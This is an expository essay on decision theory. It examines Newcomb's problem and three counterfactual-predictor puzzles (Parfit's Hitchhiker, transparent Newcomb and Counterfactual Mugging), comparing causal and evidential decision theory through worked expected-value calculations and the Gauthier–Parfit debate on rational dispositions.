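# Counterfactual Predictors: Parfit's Hitchhiker, Transparent Newcomb and Counterfactual Mugging

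## Predictors, choices and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anyone or anything that chooses, ought to act given its beliefs and desires. Some of its hardest problems involve a counterfactual predictor, which knows what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise and rewards or punishes the agent for it. Most of the discussion has focused on three thought experiments: Parfit's Hitchhiker, the transparent Newcomb problem and Counterfactual Mugging. All three are easier to follow for a reader who knows an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, because the two standard theories of rational choice were defined largely by their disagreement over it.

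### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. The version here comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which proposes a rival to both standard theories. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and gone away. It put the $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only box B, and left box B empty otherwise. The agent can now take only box B ("one-box") or take both boxes ("two-box").

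| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both standard theories recommend the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They differ over which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act. The agent asks how likely the million is, supposing that she one-boxes, and then how likely it is, supposing that she two-boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor the sums are:

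- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the first figure as $999,000 in one place, but correct it later.) EDT would recommend one-boxing even if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

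Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act can bring about. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. Call the probability that box B is full p, whatever p may be. Then the sums are:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so CDT recommends it. A causal decision theorist expects to find box B empty, since a good predictor will have foreseen that she would take both boxes. She still thinks that leaving the $1,000 would have made her $1,000 poorer.

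The causal argument relies on dominance, the principle that an agent should choose one act over another if it does better in every state of the world. Without qualification, this principle is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He ignores that studying raises his chance of passing. A one-boxer can try the same reply against the two-boxer. The million is much more likely to be there if the agent one-boxes, so the box's contents seem no more independent of the agent's choice than the exam result is of studying.

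Nozick had considered this reply in his original essay and rejected it. He explained why again in a letter that makes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*. Suppose a man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful genetic disease, and the gene responsible also makes its carriers inclined towards scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the inclination. The man would somewhat prefer to be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that S was his father and that he will therefore die young. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for this reason, because the choice of career changes what the man should believe about his parentage but not the parentage itself. On this view, dominance fails only if the act influences the state of the world, not if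 it is merely evidence about it.

I find Nozick's conclusion about the baseball player very hard to dispute, but his argument is weaker when extended to Newcomb's problem. Nozick conceded that a clear case does not settle a hard one that resembles it. Anyone who draws the parallel must also explain why the hard case is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the cases are parallel because a predictor, unlike a gene, builds a model of the agent's reasoning.

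People have never agreed on whether to take one box or two. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing, while the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Philosophers, by contrast, lean towards two-boxing. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, reports in *Survey Results* that 31% of the 1,071 respondents counted in its 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and 39% two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives figures of 21% and 73% for decision theorists, though only 48 of them answered.

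### Priors, updating, policies and precommitment

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without seeing into box B. In the problems about counterfactual predictors, she learns a good deal before she chooses, and the dispute is about how that information should affect her choice. Discussing this dispute requires four more terms.

A prior is the probability an agent assigns to an event before making some observation. If it rains on 30 mornings out of 100 in a town, a commuter there who hasn't yet looked outside has a prior of 30% for rain.

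Updating means replacing that probability with one conditional on what the agent has observed. Suppose the commuter finds a neighbour's wet umbrella in the stairwell. A wet umbrella is there on 27 of the 30 rainy mornings and 3 of the 70 dry ones. Of the 30 mornings with a wet umbrella, 27 are rainy, so her probability for rain rises to 90%. In the standard forms of CDT and EDT, an agent updates first and then compares the acts open to her.

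A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "If the umbrella is wet, take the bus; if it is dry, cycle." The commuter could choose this policy the night before, or she could wait until she reaches the stairwell and work out the best thing to do then. She will do the same thing either way, because how she would respond to the umbrella does not affect whether it is wet. The two methods can lead to different acts when a predictor arranges what an agent sees according to how she would respond.

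Precommitment is a step taken in advance that fixes a later choice or penalises departing from it. Someone who wants to give up smoking might hand a friend $500, to be forfeited at the first cigarette. Precommitment matters to CDT in particular. Suppose a causal decision theorist hears about Newcomb's boxes before the predictor has made its prediction, and someone offers her a contract that will force her to one-box. Signing would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, so the million would be an effect of her signing. By the figures above, she should be willing to give up almost $979,000 of her expected winnings to be bound. If she were offered the same contract an hour after the prediction, she should refuse it even if it were free.

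Some of Gardner's correspondents had noticed that timing matters. If the predictor had not yet made its prediction, they would try to decide on one box, and a few hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives a more careful version of the idea, in which causal decision theorists can accept that it is rational to become disposed to one-box before the problem arises, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes.

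### Foreseeing what will happen and knowing what would have happened

It does little harm to picture the predictor in Newcomb's original problem as someone who has seen the future. The agent will face the boxes and choose, so a reliable report of the actual future would tell the predictor everything it needs. (If the report came from someone who had watched the choice, the choice would be a cause of what is in box B, and CDT would have a reason to recommend one-boxing.) For a counterfactual predictor the picture is wrong, and an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows why.

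In Schwarz's *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals* (2008), a time traveller offers a player a game. The player may toss a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. The traveller adds that every fair coin tossed today will land tails, which he knows because he saw the results before he travelled back. A player who decides to toss can therefore be confident of losing $1, and would have done better to refuse.

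Now suppose she refuses. The traveller cannot tell her how her coin would have landed if she had tossed it, because he saw only the day as it actually went, and on that day she didn't toss it. Schwarz says the traveller lacks "middle knowledge", a term from theology for God's knowledge of what would happen in circumstances that never come about. As far as anyone can say, the untossed coin had an even chance of heads, so the game she turned down had an expected value of ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. Schwarz meant the example as a puzzle for decision theory, since on one way of calculating, each choice looks mistaken on the assumption that she makes it. The example also shows that foresight alone does not reveal what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

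A counterfactual predictor can answer questions that the traveller cannot, at least when they are about an agent's choice and not about a coin. It knows what she would do if she were offered a deal, even if nobody ever offers it. It cannot learn this by watching the future. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, reserves the word "foreknowledge" for beliefs about the future that are caused by the events they concern. An event that never happens causes no beliefs, so nobody can have foreknowledge, in this sense, of what someone would have done. The predictor has to get its information from the agent as she is now. Nozick imagined a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mental model, notes on scratch paper and a computer simulation. Any of these can be applied to a situation that the agent will never face.

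Schwarz ended by doubting his own example. On a common view, what would have happened depends on which possible worlds are most similar to the actual one. If so, he was not sure that anyone could tell us about the actual world without also telling us about the counterfactual ones. He may well be right about a traveller who reports everything, including how the agent's brain is wired. That traveller could perhaps work out what the agent would have done, and would then be a counterfactual predictor as well as a witness. But a traveller who reports only results can still tell us what happened without telling us what would have happened.

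Perfect accuracy creates a further difficulty. Suppose a driver gives lifts to town only to people who will pay on arrival, and never makes a mistake. Asking what a person who never pays would do in town seems to describe a contradiction, since she can never be there, and anything follows from a contradiction. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, an essay on the problem, considers letting the driver pick up a non-payer by mistake one time in 10,000. The question then makes sense again, because she has a coherent way to reach town. But an agent might reasonably treat a nearly perfect driver differently from a perfect one. The essay's preferred solution is to ask how the agent's decision procedure responds to an input, here the observations "I was in the desert" and "now I am in town". A procedure can have a definite response to an input that it will never truthfully receive. I think this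 is the right way to understand the predictors in what follows, whether or not they are perfect.

### The three problems

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert. The driver can predict very accurately whether she will pay $1,000 once she is in the city, and will take her there only if the prediction is that she will. The question is whether she should pay after she has arrived safely and nothing can force her to.

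In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw that both boxes were full. She sees that both are full and must decide whether to leave the $1,000.

Counterfactual Mugging involves a predictor, usually called Omega, that is assumed to be honest and highly reliable. Before tossing a fair coin, Omega decides that on tails it will ask the agent for $100, and that on heads it will pay her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

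In each case the agent already knows the outcome when she chooses. She is in the city, can see the million, or knows that the coin landed tails. Yet her choice in that situation helped determine whether the situation arose, or on what terms. The hitchhiker would probably still be in the desert if she were not the sort of person who pays, and an agent disposed to take both full boxes would probably be looking at an empty one. Counterfactual Mugging differs because the coin alone decides whether Omega asks for money. The agent's answer determines how much she would have received had the coin landed heads. LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, distinguishes it from the other two because the benefit of being a payer goes to a version of the agent who, given that the coin landed tails, does not exist.

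Knowing the outcome also changes which theories disagree. EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's original problem because the choice is evidence about what is in box B. When the agent can already see the million, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends taking the extra $1,000, as CDT does. Both theories likewise recommend keeping the driver's money in Parfit's Hitchhiker and refusing to pay Omega in Counterfactual Mugging. Followers of either theory would gladly have committed to the opposite choices if they had been offered the chance before the predictor filled the boxes, the driver stopped or the coin was tossed, so the dispute is about what an agent should do if she never had that chance.

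## Parfit's Hitchhiker and promises that cannot be enforced

Parfit's Hitchhiker, the oldest of the three problems, began as one paragraph in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), a book of moral philosophy. Parfit was examining the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. He imagined a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The man stops the only other driver and offers her a great reward for taking him home. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay when they arrive.

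The man cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The driver can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert.

Deciding to keep his promise would get the man home, but Parfit argued that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make this decision, the man must believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests. If that belief is true, he is not someone who is never self-denying.

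Parfit didn't think this story was an objection to the Self-interest Theory. The theory gives the man the aim of having his life go well, and being never self-denying is bad for his life. If he can make himself trustworthy, the theory implies that he should, even though it also implies that he will act irrationally when he pays. Parfit defended this combination with a case he named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer move him and the robber can only flee. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", because taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, even though the man acts irrationally under its influence.

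Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, turned the story into a test of decision theories. In his version, the traveller is about to die of thirst, the price of a lift is $100, and both parties are perfectly selfish. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading facial expressions. The traveller says he will pay, but Ekman tells him he is lying and drives off. Yudkowsky agreed with Parfit that such an agent would do better to change himself, but he thought this counted heavily against CDT, because an agent that could modify itself and expected to meet such problems would soon stop following the theory. He wanted a theory that its followers would have no reason to abandon, and he said that an agent following his timeless decision theory would pay the driver without any precommitment.

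### Why both standard theories keep the money

The usual figures come from Yudkowsky and Soares. The driver charges $1,000 and detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent considers being left to die as bad as losing $1,000,000. The puzzle also requires that the agent care only about her money and her life. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, acknowledges that an honest reader would keep the promise. If breaking it would make the agent feel worse than losing $1,000 would, CDT and EDT both recommend paying.

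Once a causal decision theorist reaches town, the rescue is over, and nothing she does at the cash machine can put her back in the desert. Paying would only cost her $1,000, so she refuses.

An evidential decision theorist in the desert would be very glad to learn that she would pay, since the driver rescues 99% of those who would pay and 1% of those who would not. In town, she already knows she has been rescued, so her choice is no longer evidence about whether she survives, just as her choice in Transparent Newcomb is not evidence about a million she can already see. Paying is now evidence only that she will be $1,000 poorer, so she refuses too.

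Now go back to the desert. Either agent can run through this reasoning in advance, so neither can honestly say that she will pay. The driver will almost certainly notice. The expected results for the two kinds of agent are:

- An agent who would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- An agent who would refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Before the driver has looked at her, a follower of either theory should therefore be willing to give up as much as $979,010 in expected value to become someone who pays, but once she is in town she would give up nothing for it.

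### How well the driver must read faces

The driver does not need to be anything like 99% accurate for payers to do better. Let p be the driver's accuracy, C the price of the lift and L the loss to an agent who is left behind, and suppose that the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers. A payer gets a lift with probability p, and a refuser with probability 1 − p. Their expected losses are:

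- Payer: pC + (1 − p)L
- Refuser: pL

The payer loses less when pC + (1 − p)L < pL. Collecting the terms in p gives L < p(2L − C), so payers do better when

p > L/(2L − C).

With L at $1,000,000 and C at $1,000, the threshold is 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%, so the driver only needs to predict slightly better than a coin toss.

This threshold is so low because Yudkowsky made the stakes so high. Parfit's traveller faced only an unpleasant night, and the reward he offered was large. If the night would be as bad for him as losing $400, the driver's skill matters a great deal more:

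| Loss if left behind | Price of the lift | Accuracy above which payers do better |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 50.03% |
| $400 | $100 | 57.1% |
| $400 | $300 | 80% |

In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) estimates that real lie detectors, such as polygraphs, brain and thermal imaging and voice stress analysis, have a sensitivity and specificity (success rates with true and false statements) of between 70% and 80%. He warns that their accuracy is hard to determine, partly because it depends on the examiner's skill. At 70%, a payer in the deadly version of the problem expects to lose $300,700 and a refuser $700,000. A traveller offering $300 to avoid a night that would cost him $400 would do better as a refuser at 70%, and equally well either way at 80%.

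These are figures for instruments, and a driver judging a stranger by the roadside may well do worse. This hardly matters when the agent's life is at stake. As Arbital points out, a driver who is only "fairly good at reading faces" can change the agent's chance of survival by enough to justify paying $1,000. The driver also doesn't have to be equally accurate with both kinds of agent. Suppose she is credulous and picks up 90% of payers and 80% of refusers. Payers then expect to lose $100,900 and refusers $200,000. In general, payers do better if their chance of a lift, divided by a refuser's chance, is greater than L/(L − C), which is 1.001 with the usual figures. If the driver treats both kinds alike, for example by picking up everybody, refusers do better.

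The driver's accuracy about this particular agent is what matters. Parfit noted that it would be even better to seem trustworthy while remaining self-interested, and a gifted liar might manage it. He thought many people could not, and that cheap, accurate lie detectors might one day make everyone transparent.

Detecting lies is also not quite the same as predicting payment. A traveller who sincerely means to pay but changes her mind at the cash machine did not lie in the desert, so a perfect lie detector would not catch her. The driver in Arbital's version tries to address this by asking whether she has really thought through what she will do, and whether she suspects that she will think differently in the city. A driver who skipped these questions could be excellent at detecting lies and still lose a good deal of money.

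### Whether a good disposition makes its acts rational

This arithmetic is about which kind of person it is better to be, but doesn't settle whether the agent should hand over $1,000 once she is in town. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that she should, and he and Parfit disagreed about it for years.

Gauthier's best-known statement of his view is in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) summarises the view as holding that a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for the agent, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. On this view, trustworthiness is rational because trustworthy travellers get home, and paying is rational because it results from being trustworthy.

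Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gave a more careful argument, using a case adapted from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that will ripen a week apart, and each would do better with the other's help. The farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. He is a poor deceiver and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so, like the hitchhiker, he will get no help if he would not return it, and he will have to harvest alone.

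Gauthier denied that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do here in the way that it is the best a poor liar can do. Being a poor liar restricts what the farmer is able to do, but being rational only means choosing among the acts open to him according to his reasons. Gauthier concluded that if a person's aim is that his life go well, and acting successfully on his reasons makes it go worse than it might have, then the standard account is wrong about what his reasons are.

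Gauthier proposed that ways of deliberating should be judged by all their effects, including the acts they make possible. A farmer can give a sincere assurance today only if he will treat it as binding rather than reconsider after his own harvest, and his life goes better if he can give one. Gauthier concluded that this way of deliberating is rational, and that the acts it selects are rational too.

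Gauthier's test for whether an agent should keep an assurance is whether keeping it will leave her better off than if she had given none. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may therefore break his word if the friend will hardly mind. A buyer who sincerely offers $100 for an object that he could have had for $50 must pay the $100, provided that the object is worth that much to him. The hitchhiker's assurance easily passes the test. Paying leaves her $1,000 poorer, but without the assurance the driver would have left her to die.

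Threats normally fail the test. If someone threatens to do something against her own interests and the threat does not work, carrying it out leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. Paying Omega in Counterfactual Mugging seems to fail for a similar reason. Once the coin has landed tails, being disposed to pay has gained the agent nothing and is about to cost her $100. So someone who accepts Gauthier's case for paying the driver still needs another argument for paying Omega.

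Parfit's main counterexample is set on a desert island with two inhabitants. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and uses them to make the other his slave. The slave can escape only by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, and it is rational for him to do so, since threatening him would then be pointless. But the bomber forgets that the slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire, the former slave should keep his coconut and die.

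By Parfit's account, Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later retreated to the view that it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. This seems to resolve the coconut case, because being disposed to ignore threats has turned out to be a disaster. Parfit responded by changing the story so that the disposition had saved the man's life earlier and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did then make his life go better, even if it kills him now. Gauthier's revised view therefore still implies that he should refuse, which is very hard to believe.

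Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for the agent. This gives the right answer about the man with the coconut, but Parfit saw that it no longer makes it rational to keep the promises Gauthier wanted to defend. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating, but it no longer helps them when the time comes to perform, unless they happen to be negotiating something else. The hitchhiker's trustworthiness helped her greatly in the desert, but it no longer benefits her by the time she reaches the cash machine.

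Parfit finished this reply in 1994 and said that he had not considered Gauthier's most recent work, so he did not discuss the test in *Assure and Threaten*. The test handles the original coconut story, since being blown up is worse than remaining a slave whose life is still worth living. If the test covers commitments to ignore threats as well as assurances, the revised story still seems to be a problem for it, because dying on the beach today is better than having died earlier, as would have happened without the commitment.

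The examples reflect a disagreement between Gauthier and Parfit about what makes an act rational. Gauthier accepted that beliefs have their own standard, truth, so a false belief stays false however useful it is. He denied that particular acts have a comparable standard independent of the way of deliberating that produces them. Parfit thought they do. In Parfit's view, the traveller needs the disposition to pay, because the driver responds to that disposition. The payment is an unwelcome side effect, and a person can have good reason to accept a side effect without any reason to welcome it.

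Parfit's coconut example is a strong objection to the idea that acts are always rational when they follow from useful dispositions. It does not show that the hitchhiker should keep her money, and Parfit did not claim that it did. He argued that the benefits of being trustworthy are not enough to show that keeping a costly promise is rational, but he allowed in *Reasons and Persons* that there might be other grounds for thinking it is.

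### The toxin puzzle

Much of the appeal of the hitchhiker case comes from the driver, who saved a life and is about to be cheated. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case with no such victim. An eccentric billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight. If you have it, the money will be in your account the next morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it whether or not you drink.

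The money is harder to win than it first looks. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you do not intend to drink the toxin, and the scanner will find no intention. The contract forbids you to create another reason to drink it, such as by agreeing to give your fortune to a political party you dislike if you don't. It also rules out hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. You can only keep telling yourself that you will drink the toxin, while knowing that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to.

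Kavka concluded that people cannot intend whatever they like, because reasons for acting constrain intentions just as evidence constrains beliefs. In his toxin puzzle, the million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it.

Gauthier would drink the toxin. He asked his critics to imagine that, just before midnight, you could have yourself strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, becoming a millionaire would be worth a wretched night and a day's illness. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same million without the wretched night, so Gauthier thought it must be rational too. He added that it would be "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

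The couch case shows that the million is worth a day's illness, which Kavka never denied. The person on the couch has no decision to make in the morning, whereas the person who relied on willpower still needs a reason to drink once the money is in the bank. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues against Gauthier that a rational intention to drink does not make the drinking rational. Wapner built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, then judged the action it recommended to be irrational.

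The puzzle also differs from the hitchhiker's in that Kavka's scanner detects only what you intend at midnight. You could sincerely intend to drink, change your mind the next morning and keep the million without having deceived anyone. The driver wants her $1,000, so she cares about what the traveller will actually do. If she predicts actions as well as the scanner detects intentions, changing his mind in town will not help the traveller, because she will have predicted that too.

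Someone who would pay the driver but pour the toxin down the sink may be motivated mainly by the debt. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a similar explanation for people who would pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, although they consider the two problems precisely equivalent.

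## Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

The transparent Newcomb problem is a cleaner test than Parfit's Hitchhiker of whether to give up money for something one already has, because nobody has saved the agent's life or is waiting for her money. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped found CDT, gave an early version in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). There, the subject takes whatever is in the opaque box and sees what it is before deciding whether to take the $1,000 from the other box as well.

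Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, counts this as the transparent problem. That seems right, since what matters is that the agent knows about the million before she chooses. Greene also notes that Parfit, Gauthier and the philosopher John Broome use "transparency" in another sense, to describe an agent whose choices other people can predict.

### An agent who defies the prediction

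In Newcomb's original problem, the agent chooses without looking, so the predictor has only one choice to predict. When she can look first, her choice may depend on whether box B is full or empty. For example, an agent who enjoys proving predictors wrong will take both boxes if she sees the million, but if box B is empty she will take only that box and get nothing.

Now suppose the predictor must fill box B if she will in fact one-box, and leave it empty if she will two-box. If the predictor fills the box, she two-boxes, so it should have left the box empty. If the predictor leaves the box empty, she one-boxes, so it should have filled the box.

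Knowing more about the agent would not help the predictor. Even a neuroscientist with a complete map of your brain could not correctly predict which hand you will raise next if she had to show you her prediction first and you were determined to raise the other hand. She might know exactly how you would respond to a card that says "left" and to one that says "right", but neither card would be correct.

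An agent with the opposite habit causes a milder difficulty. If she one-boxes when she sees a full box and two-boxes when she sees an empty one, the predictor will be right whether or not it fills the box, so the rule doesn't determine which it should do.

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* argues that no predictor can follow this rule with every possible agent, because of the defiant agent. A comment on *Rational Agents Win*, a LessWrong story in which a player opens the opaque box first, makes the same objection to an infallible predictor. Some statements of the problem use the simple rule anyway. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a demon puts in the million if she has predicted one-boxing and nothing if she has predicted two-boxing. This causes few problems when participants would act the same way whatever they saw. Schwarz's demon is also only "very good at predicting",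 so her errors about a few defiant participants would not make the story impossible.

### Drescher's rule

The computer scientist Gary Drescher avoided the difficulty in his book *Good and Real* (2006) by changing what the predictor predicts. His predictor simulates the agent seeing $1,000,000 in box B, and puts the money in the real box if and only if the simulated agent one-boxes, regardless of what she would do if she saw the box empty.

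Under this rule, the defiant agent gets an empty box B because her simulation sees the million and takes both boxes. The real agent then takes only the empty box out of spite. Someone on LessWrong had objected that nothing Omega did could satisfy the problem's conditions for such a person. Drescher replied that the conditions never required an empty box to be a correct prediction of what she would do when she saw it.

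It also follows that nobody can tell from an agent's behaviour at an empty box whether the predictor was right. Drescher considers an agent who would have one-boxed at a full box, but finds the box empty and takes the $1,000. The predictor was wrong, even though she two-boxed, because it was forecasting what she would do if the box were full. Drescher adds that she is correct to take the $1,000.

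A predictor could instead simulate the agent looking at an empty box, and fill the real box if and only if she would one-box there. The three rules treat the four possible kinds of agent as follows:

| What the agent would do | Forecast must match her actual choice | Drescher's rule | Predictor simulates an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever she sees | Full | Full | Full |
| Two-box whatever she sees | Empty | Empty | Empty |
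| One-box if box B is full, two-box if it is empty | Full or empty | Full | Empty |
| Two-box if box B is full, one-box if it is empty | Impossible | Empty | Full |

The problem is very different if the predictor instead simulates what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. The defiant agent, who leaves with nothing under Drescher's rule, now finds the million, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. She only has to be willing to leave the $1,000 behind when the other box is empty, and with a perfect predictor she will never find it empty.

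In the LessWrong discussion *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem*, contributors disagreed about whether it makes sense to be willing to one-box even when the box is visibly empty. One argued that it does, because if you can manage this, "you never actually have to". Another replied that it is important to change one's behaviour in response to new evidence. The first argument is weaker if the predictor is fallible, because some people who are willing to one-box at an empty box will then have to do it. Drescher's book includes a case with two simulations, in which he thinks it rational to give up the $1,000 while looking at an empty box. He later said that Counterfactual Mugging makes the same point more simply.

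### Whether there is a fact about what she would do

Drescher describes the prediction in two ways, which he treats as equivalent. The predictor works out either what the agent's physical configuration would do, according to the laws of physics, if she were looking at the million, or what her "source code" returns for that input. Neither requires her ever to see the money. Similarly, an engineer could establish from a pocket calculator's circuits that it would show 391 if someone entered 17 × 23, even if nobody ever does.

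A person's choice can depend on more than what is in the box. Arbital describes a trick that Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota noticed. The agent has until the end of the day to choose, and resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, rises that day. A predictor can find this resolution by reading her mind, but to predict her choice it must also forecast the index. If she finds the box full and trusts the predictor, she can buy options that pay off if the index rises.

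An empty box is harder to profit from. It suggests that the index would have fallen if the box had been full. Before betting on a fall, she must be confident that her trades do not move the index and that she would have made the same resolution if she had seen the million.

It is also hard to check how good the predictor is. The agent's choice shows whether the forecast was right only when box B is full, because an agent who sees an empty box never faces the situation that the forecast was about. In Arbital's version, everyone who has seen a full box has one-boxed, while some people who saw an empty box have been indignant. According to Arbital, they are probably wrong about what they would have done, given Omega's accuracy in the cases we can test. But a predictor that filled the box only for the few agents it was surest about would have the same perfect record with full boxes, and would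 wrongly leave many one-boxers with an empty one. To rule this out, we would need to know something about how the predictor works.

All this assumes there is a fact about what the agent would do. Some philosophers deny this when the choice is free, and the dispute is much older than Newcomb's problem. In the sixteenth century, the Jesuit theologian Luis de Molina argued that God has middle knowledge of what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. Critics such as the philosopher Robert Adams have asked what could make claims of this kind true. It can't be the person's actual choice if she never faces the situation. If her character or her brain guaranteed the choice, it would not be free in Molina's sense.

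The same doubt applies to any choice that depends on chance. Suppose the agent would toss a coin on seeing the million and let the coin decide. There may be no fact about how it would have landed, just as there was none about the untossed coin in Schwarz's time-travel story. The predictor can still follow Drescher's rule, because the rule depends on the result of an actual simulation. The predictor tosses a simulated coin and fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes. But the simulated coin will match a real one only half the time, so the predictor cannot be accurate about this agent. If an agent has a 99% chance of one-boxing, the predictor can be right 99% of the time by predicting that she will one-box. An opponent of middle knowledge can therefore accept the transparent problem, as long as the predictor is not supposed to know how an unsettled choice would turn out.

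Someone who accepts facts about counterfactual choices can still be a two-boxer. A causal decision theorist can accept the conditionals the predictor relies on, such as "If she saw the million, she would take both boxes". She rejects a different conditional, "If I took both boxes now, box B would be empty", because nothing she does now can remove the money. Accepting it would mean reasoning backwards from a choice to what must have happened earlier. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), calls such conditionals "back-tracking" and is not persuaded by them. William Lane Craig, a defender of middle knowledge, thinks they are appropriate when the predictor has foreknowledge, and he favours one-boxing in Newcomb's original problem.

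### Why both standard theories take both boxes

Greene illustrates the causal argument with a story from the philosopher James Joyce. A psychologist offers you $1,000. He says that last Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. In Greene's transparent version, he also tells you whether the money is there. Accepting makes you $1,000 richer either way, so CDT recommends it.

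EDT also recommends taking both boxes when box B is visibly full, because the agent's choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there. If she supposes that she takes both, she should conclude, as Arbital puts it, "Omega made its first mistake!" rather than that her eyes are deceiving her.

The evidential argument requires the agent to be extremely sure of what she sees. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and consider a million agents who would take both boxes if box B looked full. The predictor leaves box B empty for 990,000 of them and fills it for 10,000. Now suppose that one empty box in every 99,000 looks full, because of a trick of the light or a practical joke. Ten of these agents will then see a million dollars that isn't there, so of the 10,010 who see a full box, about one in 1,000 is seeing an illusion. Agents who would one-box almost never see such an illusion,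 because the predictor leaves so few of their boxes empty. A one-in-1,000 chance of missing out on $1,000,000 costs about $1,000 on average, which is all that box A is worth.

If illusions are any more common than this, EDT recommends one-boxing. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because doing so cannot turn a real million into an illusion. An agent who is holding the money, as in Gibbard and Harper's version, can perhaps be sure enough that it is real for EDT to recommend taking the $1,000. An evidential decision theorist who has only the psychologist's word for the deposit should probably turn down his offer.

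EDT also has the odd consequence that an agent may prefer not to see what is in a box. Suppose that, in Newcomb's original problem, somebody offers to open box B before the agent chooses, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. The agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she should expect $11,000. If she doesn't look, she will take only box B and should expect $990,000. She should therefore be willing to pay almost $979,000 to keep the box closed.

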